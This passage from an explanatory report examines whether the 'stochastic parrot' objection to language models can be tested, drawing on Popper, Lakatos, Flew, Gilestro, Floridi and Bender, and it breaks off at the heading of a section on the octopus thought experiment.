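# Can the "statistical mimicry" objection to language models still be proved wrong?

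## What the objection says, and what makes a claim testable

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using statistical patterns from a very large body of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Since about 2020, a number of linguists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have held that the models reproduce patterns in their training text and do not reason or understand. This claim comes in many versions, with different authors and different tests, and in this report "the mimicry objection" refers to all of them. It was never a fringe view. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model that learns only from text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.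 Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Whether the improvement counts against the objection depends on what the objection implied would not happen. Working that out requires some detail about how the models work and what makes a claim testable.

### How a model comes to produce text

A language model is first trained to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The model's penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal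 numbers that determine its output, to make this penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this across the whole body of text. To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the process.

A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, so it may follow an exam question with more questions instead of an answer. To make it more useful, developers train it further on examples of good replies and on people's ratings. Since late 2024, many developers have also given models problems whose answers a program can check. They let the model write out long chains of intermediate steps and reward the attempts that end correctly. A model trained this way is a reasoning model. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by the team behind the International AI Safety Report, describes such models as still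 a recent development in January 2025. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says they had become common by the report's 2026 edition, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* adds that improvements increasingly come from training after the initial round.

This makes the phrase "it only predicts the next word" ambiguous. The phrase still correctly describes how a reasoning model produces output, one token at a time, but it describes what training rewards only for the base model. Later stages of training shift the probabilities away from what would probably come next in a document and towards what tends to lead to a correct answer.

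Most people use neither kind of model on its own. They use a product in which the model can search the web, run code or consult a proof checker. If such a product multiplies two nine-digit numbers correctly, the model may have worked out the digits itself or written one line of code and copied the result, and these are evidence of different abilities. *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), an attack on the objection by the neurobiologist Gilestro, distinguishes five things that people call "LLMs", from the base model to the deployed product. Gilestro makes his strongest claims about intelligence for systems with tools and feedback, and very few for base models. Critics need to be equally careful. A success by a system with a code interpreter does not refute a claim about base models, and a failure by a base model from 2020 shows little about a reasoning model.

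### The 2021 definition

The best-known version of the objection comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Much of the paper concerns the harms of ever larger models, such as the biases they absorb from the web. It also defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely those forms are to go together, "but without any reference to meaning". It calls such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance. Bender and colleagues were writing about BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, before reasoning models existed.

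"Stitching together" describes how a model produces its output, and how much the claim rules out depends on the size of the pieces. If the pieces are long, such as whole phrases and stock solutions, the claim is risky, because it implies that the output should stay close to the training text and that the model should fail where no stored piece fits. If a piece can be a single word, the claim rules out almost nothing, because every sentence in this paragraph is also stitched together from forms its author has seen before. Older programs called n-gram models clearly did stitch text together. They chose each word based on the few words before it, usually five or fewer. Newer models use far longer stretches of text. Most long stretches never occur twice, so a table of past continuations would not help, and much of the later dispute is about what the network does instead.

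"Without reference to meaning" is a different sort of claim, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue for it mainly from how the models are trained. They reason that a language pairs forms with meanings but the training data contain only forms, so the model has no access to meaning. They conclude that it produces text without any intention to communicate or any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Bender and Alexander Koller had made the underlying case in 2020, with a thought experiment about an octopus. The argument doesn't depend on how well a model performs, so if it is sound, it covers every model that learns from text alone. It is less clear how far it covers reasoning models, because their training also uses a signal about whether their answers were right.

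The same paper also appeals to experiment. It argues that carefully changing test data to remove accidental cues shows that no understanding is taking place. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT came close to human performance on a test that presents an argument and asks which of two statements is consistent with it. A research group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice. When researchers altered the data so that these words no longer helped, BERT's performance dropped to roughly random guessing. Here the objection implied something definite, that the score should collapse without the cue, and BERT's score on that test did. Someone has to repeat the manipulation on a later model to extend the finding to it.

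Bender still holds to this description. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she writes that a language model captures the distribution of word forms in text, and that people use it to repeatedly output a likely next word. She offers this as an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that such systems reason.

### The AI effect

Long before language models existed, people suspected critics of changing the standard for intelligence whenever a machine met it. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described this as an "odd paradox" of the field that leaves AI researchers with only the problems they have not solved.

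The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made a similar remark around 1970. People usually quote it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which makes it a joke about the name of a research field. According to *CV*, a page on his website, he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He was criticizing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must then find another word for whatever a machine or an animal does. Anyone who seriously held that definition could never be proved wrong in an argument about machine intelligence, so they could never learn anything from one.

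Chess is the standard example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who went on to win the match. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a reprinted New York Times report, quotes Hofstadter's reaction: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that music and literature were different. In the same article, the philosopher John Searle said that chess is mathematically trivial, that a machine that plays it well is no more important than a pocket calculator, and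 that human intelligence requires consciousness. After Deep Blue won the rematch, McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, remarked on how many people were rushing to assure others that the machine was not actually intelligent.

Searle and Hofstadter made different kinds of claim, though both can look like examples of the AI effect. Searle required consciousness, which no chess result bears on, whereas Hofstadter had made a prediction that could fail. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two matches, calls the prediction "thoroughly disproved by the event", and Hofstadter gave up the belief behind it. He also had some reason to change his mind about chess rather than about the machine. As Davis points out, Deep Blue could not have answered whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Someone who concludes that chess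 needs less intelligence than everyone supposed may have learned something about chess. The AI effect is a pattern in people's verdicts, which psychologists have since looked for in experiments, and the pattern alone does not show that the verdicts are wrong.

### Forbidden observations and rescued theories

For about a century, philosophers of science have worked on the difference between learning from a failure and explaining it away. Popper (1962), in *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could fit any behaviour. A man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one could both be said to feel inferior, the first needing to prove that he dares to commit a crime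 and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, by an amount that could be calculated beforehand, and the photographs of 1919 might have shown no such shift.

Popper concluded that a claim is falsifiable, and so belongs to science, if it rules out some possible observation. He wrote, "The more a theory forbids, the better it is." Evidence counts in favour of a claim only if an observation the claim forbids could have turned up and did not.

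A single black swan would refute the claim that all swans are white. If somebody finds one, a defender might reply that all *real* swans are white, so the black bird cannot be a real swan. This new claim sounds much like the original, but no bird could refute it, because the defender has made whiteness part of what "swan" means. Popper grants that a rescue of this kind is always possible, but thinks the theory then loses some or all of its scientific standing. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he forbids secretly changing how a word is used. He allows open redefinition if everyone then treats the theory as a new one and tests it again.

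The defender of white swans has better options. She could retreat to "all European swans are white", which is still testable, though it rules out less than the original claim. Or she could propose that the black birds are a separate species whose skeletons differ from those of white swans in a specific way. The next black bird dissected may have an ordinary skeleton, so this version can be proved wrong in a way the first could not. Popper's rule is to accept an added assumption only when it makes the theory more testable. Revising a claim after a failure is therefore normal science, as long as the new claim could fail a new test. A revision is ad hoc if it saves the claim from the bad result and predicts nothing new.

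Popper also held that refuting a theory takes an effect that others can reproduce, not just a few stray observations. One astonishing or absurd answer from a chatbot therefore settles little. He conceded that the wording of a claim cannot show whether it is empirical, because that depends on what its defenders do when evidence counts against it. One author can treat "Language models only imitate" as a risky hypothesis while another treats it as a definition.

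Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's in London, thought Popper's standard too strict to fit good science. Scientists keep theories that the facts contradict, and they are often right to. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* notes that nobody could detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published, and that astronomers had rightly accepted his theory without waiting for it. Keeping a theory in such cases can be reasonable partly because a theory T yields a prediction O only together with side assumptions A, such as assumptions about instruments. If O fails to occur, then T and A are not both true, but logic alone does not determine which to drop.

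The mimicry objection is in this position. Let T be the claim that a model merely reproduces patterns, and let A be the assumption that its training data did not contain the questions in some exam, or close variants of them. Together, T and A predict a poor score. If the model scores well, a critic may give up T or may blame contamination, meaning that the questions were in the data. Blaming contamination is reasonable because it also makes a prediction, that the score should fall on questions written after training ended. It becomes an ad hoc revision if the critic will not accept the result of that check.

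Lakatos (1973) argues in *Science and Pseudoscience* that we should judge a whole series of theories around a common core, which he calls a research programme. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict facts that nobody expected and some of those predictions come true. Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to calculate when a comet would return, and it came back seventy-two years later. A degenerating programme is only adjusted to fit what has already happened. Lakatos's example was Marxism. By his account, it made bold predictions that failed, and its followers explained each failure afterwards. But he also thought that a programme may need decades to get going, and that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating one and try to revive it, so long as the record stays public. By that standard, a critic of language models whose first three predictions failed is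 entitled to make a fourth, if she keeps the failures on the record.

A claim can also lose its content gradually, without any single step looking like cheating. In *Theology & Falsification*, a 1950 paper, Flew imagines two explorers who find a clearing full of flowers and weeds. One of them says a gardener tends it. They keep watch and see nobody, so he says the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, and when they detect nothing, he adds that the gardener is also intangible and has no scent and makes no sound. The other explorer finally asks how this gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew called the process "death by a thousand qualifications". He argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so a sentence that denies nothing asserts nothing. This is harsher than Popper's view, in which an untestable claim is unscientific but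 may still mean something. Flew did allow that a person can stop qualifying a claim before it becomes empty. H. G. Wells's invisible man, for example, could not be seen, but a dog could still smell him.

### Three questions for every version

Some versions of the mimicry objection are like the first claim about swans, and others are closer to the last one about the gardener. Three questions help sort them.

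To be testable, a version of the objection has to rule out a result that someone could recognise, and specify the kind of system it applies to. "A base model will fail at addition in an unfamiliar number base" meets this standard, but "A model will never really understand" doesn't until its author adds how the lack of understanding would show.

The author needs to specify that observation before the test. An explanation written after the result may well be correct, but that result could not have refuted it. Only the next test can support it, and only if its wording stays the same until then.

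Judging a version of the objection requires a test result that others can reproduce, from the kind of system that version is about, with the side assumptions checked as far as possible. For some versions, nobody has run the test.

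## The charge that no result could now refute the objection

Opponents say that some versions of the objection cannot be tested. Agüera y Arcas (2022) made this charge early, in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* He was a vice president at Google Research, writing about his conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot that few outsiders could then use. He concluded that statistics "do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense."

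Agüera y Arcas told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and LaMDA correctly said that the bottle had broken. When he said he had dropped a violin on the bowling ball instead, LaMDA answered that the violin had broken. The two sentences have the same grammar, so the right answer depends on which object is fragile, and he says no page on the web described these particular accidents. A philosopher might still object that LaMDA was only manipulating symbols, with no sense of what breaking is. Agüera y Arcas compared this objection to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience. No behaviour could show whether someone is a zombie, and he thought the objection to LaMDA was hard to argue with for the same reason.

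He also made a positive case, arguing that concepts are patterns of correlation, association and generalisation, which a suitable network can learn from any kind of input. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote about colours through what she associated with them. Pink, for example, made her think of a baby's cheek. He thought understanding could be shallow or subtle, and more or less tied to the body, but he saw no point at which fake understanding becomes real. He proposed that until someone can find one, we should "just retire the idea of 'fake understanding.'" He treated feelings separately because nobody knows how to test whether a feeling is real, whereas teachers routinely test understanding.

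This argument does not account for one kind of fake understanding that researchers had already exposed by 2022. When they removed the telltale words from a test of arguments, BERT failed it. The argument does count against fake understanding that no test, however thorough, could detect. A few chosen conversations are weak evidence about LaMDA itself, and Agüera y Arcas admits in a note that its replies were sometimes nonsensical.

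### The mimicry trap

Gilestro turned this complaint into a method for sorting arguments. His "mimicry trap" has three elements. Someone believes beforehand that a thing cannot have some ability, often because of what it is made of. The thing then does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else. The person reclassifies what it did as imitation, contamination or surface patterns, and so keeps the original belief. Each element can be reasonable on its own. Together they become a trap when the person would reclassify any evidence in this way.

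His main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry in her teens. In 1772 printers refused her work because they did not believe an African woman could have written it. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that she was the author. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet." Gilestro stresses that he is comparing forms of argument, not moral situations. The printers' doubt was prejudiced, and white poets did not routinely face it, but it was about who wrote the poems, and the examination settled that. Jefferson doubted that she was a poet at all, and no poem she wrote could have settled that doubt.

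A charge of mere imitation can also be a perfectly good hypothesis, as another of Gilestro's examples shows. Bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar by watching a demonstrator. If they were only copying, they should have gone on to move the same ball. Tested alone, they rolled the closest ball instead of the farther one they had seen moved. (Gilestro's own laboratory studies insect cognition, and he declares the interest.)

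He offers seven tests for recognising the trap. Failing any one of the three "structural" tests is enough for a diagnosis. The four "symptomatic" tests pick out objections that are sometimes correct, so he diagnoses a trap only when someone uses those objections regardless of the details of the case.

| Test | Question for the critic | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | Structural |
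| Invisible absence | Are you saying that an unobservable quality is missing? | Structural |
| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow from what the thing is, whatever it does? | Structural |
| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? | Symptomatic |
| Goal-post | Did you change the criterion after something met it? | Symptomatic |
| Mechanism | Do you object to how it does the task, and not to what it does? | Symptomatic |
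| Contamination | Do you treat learning itself as a disqualification? | Symptomatic |

Gilestro finds that people who still call language models stochastic parrots fail the falsifiability test. Yet he also says that evidence from inside the models "falsifies the simplest surface-statistics accounts", so those accounts were falsifiable. The two statements are consistent only if the first is about how people defend the phrase and the second is about what it originally claimed. His revisions move toward this distinction. In February 2026, he presented the parrot critique as the latest case of a much older argumentative move. By May, he accepted that it had been a reasonable description of BERT and GPT-2, and objected to people applying it to their successors.

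### "It only predicts tokens"

A common argument holds that language models cannot reason, plan or understand because they only predict the next token. Gilestro accepts the premise but denies that the conclusion follows. At a similar level of description, brains only pass electrical and chemical signals, and no single neuron reasons. If such a description ruled out reasoning, people could not reason either. He calls the mistake a confusion between levels of description. Agüera y Arcas illustrates it with an image from the mathematician Max Newman: someone who stands close enough to the mosaics of Ravenna may decide that they are only coloured stones and cement, not pictures.

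The comparison with brains doesn't show that language models reason. A pocket calculator also only passes electrical signals, and nobody thinks it reasons. The low-level description is true of things that reason and things that don't, so we can't use it to decide whether a language model reasons. A critic can repair the argument by adding that a network can predict text well by shallow means, and that existing models do so. That claim is empirical, so the critic has to support it with evidence and can no longer rely on the word "only". Researchers can look inside a network for the shallow means, and Gilestro replies that good prediction may require compressing the training text into something more general.

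### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi is Gilestro's most important opponent, and by Gilestro's count his argument fails six of the seven tests. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) argues that acting successfully no longer requires intelligence. A sea wave and a chatbot both affect the world, but only the chatbot can learn from feedback to do it better, so Floridi counts it as a new kind of agent. He also says that it does not think, reason or understand.

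Gilestro reconstructs the argument in three lines:

1. Intelligence requires the processing of "mental content or meanings".
2. Language models work statistically on the formal structure of texts, and not on their meaning.
3. So language models lack intelligence, however sophisticated their behaviour.

Gilestro complains that once someone accepts the two premises, nothing a model does can affect the conclusion. This is true of every valid argument and isn't a fault in itself. If mammals breathe air and whales are mammals, then whales breathe air, but anyone who doubts this can still check whether whales are mammals. Gilestro's real complaint is about the second premise, since he says Floridi never describes an observation that would show that a model was working on meaning.

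The editorial supports only part of this reconstruction. Floridi wrote the second premise almost word for word, but the first is Gilestro's interpretation. The editorial never defines intelligence or uses the phrase "mental content or meanings", for which Gilestro gives no source. The interpretation is a natural one, since Floridi contrasts what models do statistically with what people do "semantically".

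Floridi finds the parrot comparison only partly right, because models put texts together in new ways, but his editorial also appeals to evidence against them. He reports that they struggle with simple mathematics and sometimes cannot make trivial inferences. He asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, called its answer idiotic, and said this illustrated the limits of a mechanism that understands nothing of the texts it handles. He noted that he wrote "was" idiotic because such errors get fixed. He counted the failure as support for his second premise, but gave no sign that its disappearance was a reason to doubt that premise.

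Floridi relied much less on failures in an interview with Public Seminar (2025). He said that "any form of AI" handles syntax and not meaning, and asked his listeners to imagine a machine assembling a million-piece puzzle of Raphael's *The School of Athens*. Onlookers see the picture emerge and assume that the machine understands it, but the machine detects only white pieces and fits them together by shape. In *AI and Semantic Pareidolia* (2025), he compares such onlookers to people who see faces in clouds. The puzzle allows a test, because if every piece had the same shape, only someone who could see the picture would know where to put them. Floridi does not say what the equivalent would be for text.

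Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, give a more formal version, using category theory. For a person in situation *h*, they define P_human(*h*) as the set of propositions that an idealised reader could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(*h*) as the set that a user takes from the model's answer. The model succeeds if P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*), meaning that everything in its answer is also in the human set. Anything outside the human set counts as a hallucination, even a true discovery, so the most a model can do is stay within that set.

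Their diagram also has an arrow for direct experience of the world, which starts from people and is not part of the model's route. They conclude that models do not solve the symbol grounding problem (how symbols come to be about things) but get round it by using texts that people have already given meaning. This may well be right about models trained only on text. But the conclusion follows from how the diagram describes models, so no answer a model gives could refute it.

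### What a result can teach

Gilestro restates his charge in terms of probability, without working an example. Let *R* be the hypothesis that a model reasons and *M* the hypothesis that it only mimics, and suppose for simplicity that one of them is true. If *E* is a good result on some test, Bayes' rule gives the probability of *R* after seeing it:

*P*(*R* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *R*) × *P*(*R*) ÷ [*P*(*E* | *R*) × *P*(*R*) + *P*(*E* | *M*) × *P*(*M*)]

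Suppose a critic thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a model reasons, and that a reasoning model would pass a test with probability 0.9. If she thinks a mimic would also pass with probability 0.9, a pass leaves her estimate that the model reasons at 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.72), or 0.2. If she thinks a mimic would pass with probability only 0.1, the same pass raises her estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

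| Chance that a mimic passes | Probability of reasoning after a pass | Probability of reasoning after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The last column shows how a model's failure affects a critic's confidence in mimicry. If she expects a mimic to do just as well as a reasoner, she can't learn from failures either, so she shouldn't cite them as evidence. If she expects a mimic to do worse, a success would count against her view, but a failure would support it. In the bottom row, a failure raises her confidence in mimicry from 0.80 to 0.97.

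The middle row could describe someone who worries about contamination. Suppose she thinks a mimic has a 0.9 chance of passing if the questions were in its training data and a 0.1 chance if they weren't, and considers the two cases equally likely. A mimic's overall chance of passing is then 0.5, so a pass raises her probability that the model is not a mimic to only 0.31. If a check then shows that the questions were new, that probability should rise to 0.69. If she instead decided at that point that a mimic would have passed anyway, she would be making an ad hoc revision.

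A stubborn sceptic can still be persuaded by evidence. One who starts at 0.01 and accepts the numbers in the bottom row moves to 0.08 after one pass, 0.45 after two and 0.88 after three. These figures assume that the tests are independent, which is generous, since one leak or shortcut can help a model on several of them. Gilestro accepts that knowing how a model was built is a legitimate reason for a low starting figure. He imagines the same model found on an alien probe, with its history unknown, and suspects that many readers would then start higher.

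He is arguing against critics who say that intelligence needs some further essence, which affects neither what a system does nor what anyone finds inside it. Every observation is then equally likely with or without the essence. He points out that electrons are also unobservable, but physicists would expect to see different things if electrons didn't exist.

Floridi described the top row of the table almost exactly in Public Seminar. A visitor who finds clean dishes in Floridi's kitchen can't tell whether he or the dishwasher cleaned them. Floridi infers that good output "says nothing, and I mean nothing" about its source or the process behind it. That is correct for ordinary plates, but a dishwasher will usually leave a badly burnt pan dirty, and a patient person won't. Someone who believes that two processes differ should be able to find a task where their results differ too, and most testable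 versions of the mimicry objection are attempts to find one.

### The concession test

Gilestro compresses his structural tests into one demand, the concession test. Suppose that models keep improving as they have over the past five years, until they match or beat human experts even on unfamiliar problems. At what point would the sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? The answer has to meet three constraints:

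- It must be operational, meaning that someone could run the test and measure the outcome.
- It must be consistent, so that a person or an animal who passed would get the same credit.
- The sceptic must specify it in advance and commit to changing the verdict if a system passes.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) is a good paper to test this on. It answers objections one by one and sets out Bayes' rule itself. Floridi, Morley and colleagues argue that language models only seem to perform abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and settle on the battery. According to the paper, the model is reproducing a pattern from the many explanations of car trouble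 in its training text.

One of the objections is that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tasks, such as professional exams and analogy puzzles. Floridi and colleagues reply that the models may have seen many similar examples, and that "sporadic outperformance is not proof of genuine reasoning ability". One good score rarely proves anything, but it may still be evidence. Their reply suggests a way to find out, which is to give the model a puzzle with a twist unlike any training example. They write that people can adapt, while the model may fail.

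This is more or less operational, since someone could write such puzzles and score the answers, although "may fail" rules out very little and the paper sets no threshold. It is also consistent, since people face the same puzzles. The paper fails the third constraint because Floridi and colleagues never say that they would change their minds if a model handled the twists as well as people do. Their other replies suggest that they might not. They expect the imitation to become more convincing as models improve. If a future model incorporated some kind of "abduction engine", they say, this "would only reinforce our point", because it would show that a language model needs an addition to perform genuine abduction.

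That last reply has some merit, and Floridi and colleagues compare the engine to a calculator added for difficult sums. But they also hold that GPT-5.1, a reasoning model, is still completing tokens when it writes out hidden intermediate steps. If a model succeeds by such steps, they can call it completion, and if it succeeds with an added engine, they can credit the engine. Among results on reasoning tasks, success on altered puzzles is therefore the most likely to count against them. They could pass the concession test by stating that they would withdraw the claim if a text-only model without tools solved newly altered puzzles as reliably as people do. Their position allows this, since they describe themselves as agnostic about future systems.

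### Winning by definition on the other side

Floridi could fairly reply that Gilestro has also settled the matter in his first premise. Gilestro defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in many environments, especially new ones, through flexible and appropriate behaviour. On this definition, a system that behaves in the right way is intelligent, and it makes no sense to ask whether something is missing behind the behaviour.

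Other defenders of language models are more vulnerable to this reply. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that prominent linguists hold models to standards, such as "grounded meaning", that come from the linguists' own theories. It then adopts the linguist Mańczak's view that language is the totality of texts and that frequency organises it. By that definition, a program trained to predict text could hardly fail to learn language. If the title of *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) is taken as a definition, no model could merely simulate reasoning. But the paper's case against the parrot metaphor is more specific, since it rests on the claim that reasoning models learn from their own output.

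Gilestro partly answers this charge. His second premise would be that current systems achieve goals flexibly in new environments, which could turn out to be false. He concedes that a sceptic may doubt whether mathematics, code and conversation are different environments or just different kinds of text. He also says that inspection could have revealed nothing but circuits for memorised text, which would have vindicated the mimicry account. His position therefore rules out some observations, though he mentions this one after describing results that went the other way. His argument is weaker when he says that functionalism is what remains once we remove the parts of a definition that no behaviour could falsify. That makes testability a condition for being part of intelligence, which someone like Floridi would dispute.

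Nor does Gilestro think that every sceptic is in the trap. He lists seven stronger positions and treats them differently:

- **Grounding, norms and the training objective.** A sceptic may say that a model's words have no causal link to perception and action, that a model follows the norms of language without recognising them as norms, or that training on human conversation produces a simulator of speakers and not a speaker. Gilestro exempts these because evidence can bear on them. Researchers can train models on images as well as text, watch how they respond to correction, and see what behaviour training actually produces. He thinks the results so far are relevant but inconclusive.
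- **Embodiment and social practice.** Perhaps nothing without a body can mean what we mean, or perhaps understanding a language requires taking part in practices such as promising and being held to account. Gilestro sets these aside because they concern meaning and selfhood, and someone could hold them while accepting everything he says about ability.
- **Agency and evaluation.** Base models have no goals of their own, and benchmarks may reward fluency or skill at taking tests. Gilestro accepts these as criticisms of particular systems and measurements, but not as objections that no system or measurement could ever answer.

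The test of ontological precedence is supposed to identify arguments that draw their conclusion from what a thing is, whatever it does. The embodiment claim, "Nothing without a body can mean what we mean", is such an argument, but Gilestro exempts it because it rules out meaning and not intelligence. Floridi denies that language models have either. If he stopped denying them intelligence and kept the rest of his position, his view of them would be much the same, and he would have a good claim to the exemption. A fair part of his disagreement with Gilestro is therefore about how to use the word "intelligence". Striano makes a similar point about Floridi's thesis in *Can artificial agents act?*, remarking that whether solving problems amounts to intelligence probably depends on the definition we adopt.

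A sceptic who appeals to grounding can dismiss everything a chatbot writes and still hold a claim that could turn out to be wrong. She might say that a model trained only on text cannot understand the word "cup", but that a robot that learned the word while handling cups could, and then name the tasks on which the robot should do better. If the robot did no better on those tasks, that should change her mind. Floridi's remark about "any form of AI" rules out this kind of test because it covers the robot too. Gilestro's charge is strongest against that remark, and it applies less well to the altered-puzzle argument that Floridi helped to write.

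The parrot claim can also be tested if someone states it precisely. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) defines a "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which holds that token co-occurrence statistics and other surface patterns ultimately explain everything a model does. It then gives models tasks resembling invented languages, and argues that the hypothesis becomes harder to maintain if their answers systematically shift in the predicted direction. But an opponent of the parrot claim chose which result would count against it, and Bender, who helped coin the phrase, denies that she was proposing an empirical hypothesis.

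## The reply that the objection was never an empirical hypothesis

In her May 2026 essay *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender says that "stochastic parrot" is a description of language models, not a hypothesis about them. If she is right, people who say a newer model has disproved the phrase are wrongly treating it as a hypothesis, and so are people like Gilestro who complain that it can't be falsified. When models write something nobody has written before, she calls it a remix.

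She has described the phrase similarly elsewhere. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* quotes her calling it "a way to make vivid the notion" that these systems do not understand, and Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) discuss it as a metaphor in *Unsafe AI for Education*. But in her 2026 encyclopedia article she offered much the same account of language models as an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that they reason, which implies that the account could be wrong.

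A description, such as "this bridge is made of oak", can also be checked and found wrong. Bender's reply works best for the part of the phrase about putting word forms together by probability. That part describes how the software works, so an engineer can confirm it from the code, and exam scores have no bearing on it. The words "without any reference to meaning" are harder to defend this way. They need an argument, because nobody can confirm them from the code.

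### What exactly the phrase describes

Margaret Mitchell, another of the 2021 paper's four authors, published her own essay in March 2026, titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. (She is not the Melanie Mitchell who wrote with Krakauer.) The title is compatible with the original definition, which applied to language models, because "AI" also covers chess programs, image classifiers and products in which a language model is only one component.

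Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, draws on Mitchell's essay and goes through the definition sentence by sentence. He stresses that its claims about intent, the world and the reader concern what a model's text is grounded in, not everything the surrounding system contains. He does not find the three equally convincing:

- **Intent.** He accepts that a model has no message of its own to send. It needs a prompt before it produces anything, and the intent behind the product is the company's.
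- **The world.** He allows that a model may have a kind of closed world of its own, built from how people talk. A chatbot with access to a timetable can say whether a train has left, but he thinks this changes little about meaning, because the state of the train reaches the model as more text.
- **The reader.** He finds this the hardest to accept, because developers use people's ratings to fit replies to an imagined reader.

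The 2021 paper supports these claims by saying that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio notes the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people doing exactly that. He answers that the data preserve the wording of those exchanges but not the intent behind them. He may be right about intent, but that does not settle whether a network trained on the wording, and then on ratings, ends up with some working model of its readers. Researchers can look for such a model, so this part of the description could turn out to be false.

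### The argument from form alone

The argument behind "without any reference to meaning" comes from Bender and Koller's 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They use "form" to mean whatever is observable about language, such as marks on a page, sounds or bytes. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns something outside language. They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of intents. The relation consists of the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use expression *e* to convey intent *i*. Understanding an utterance means working out *i* from *e*.

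They put conventional meaning between the two, as the part that stays the same whenever people use an expression. Bender's lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026) shows why conventional meaning isn't enough. A woman wondering whether to take an umbrella asks a man if it is raining, and he says yes. When she concludes that he is advising her to take the umbrella, he replies that he didn't say that. His "yes" conventionally commits him only to the claim that it is raining. Whether it was also advice depends on what he was trying to do, and listeners work that out from what they know about rain, umbrellas and each other.

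The argument then runs as follows:

1. Understanding language means getting from expressions to something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn how expressions relate to something else from the expressions alone.
4. So training on text alone cannot produce understanding.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a hypothetical model that trains on every well-formed Java program on GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. They think it would be unreasonable to expect the model to execute a program and give the right output, because the text of the programs does not include that information.

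Their better-known illustration is the octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it can at best send a vague, encouraging reply. A may find this satisfactory, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks what to do. Bender and Koller say the octopus would give itself away at this point.

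### What the octopus was supposed to get wrong

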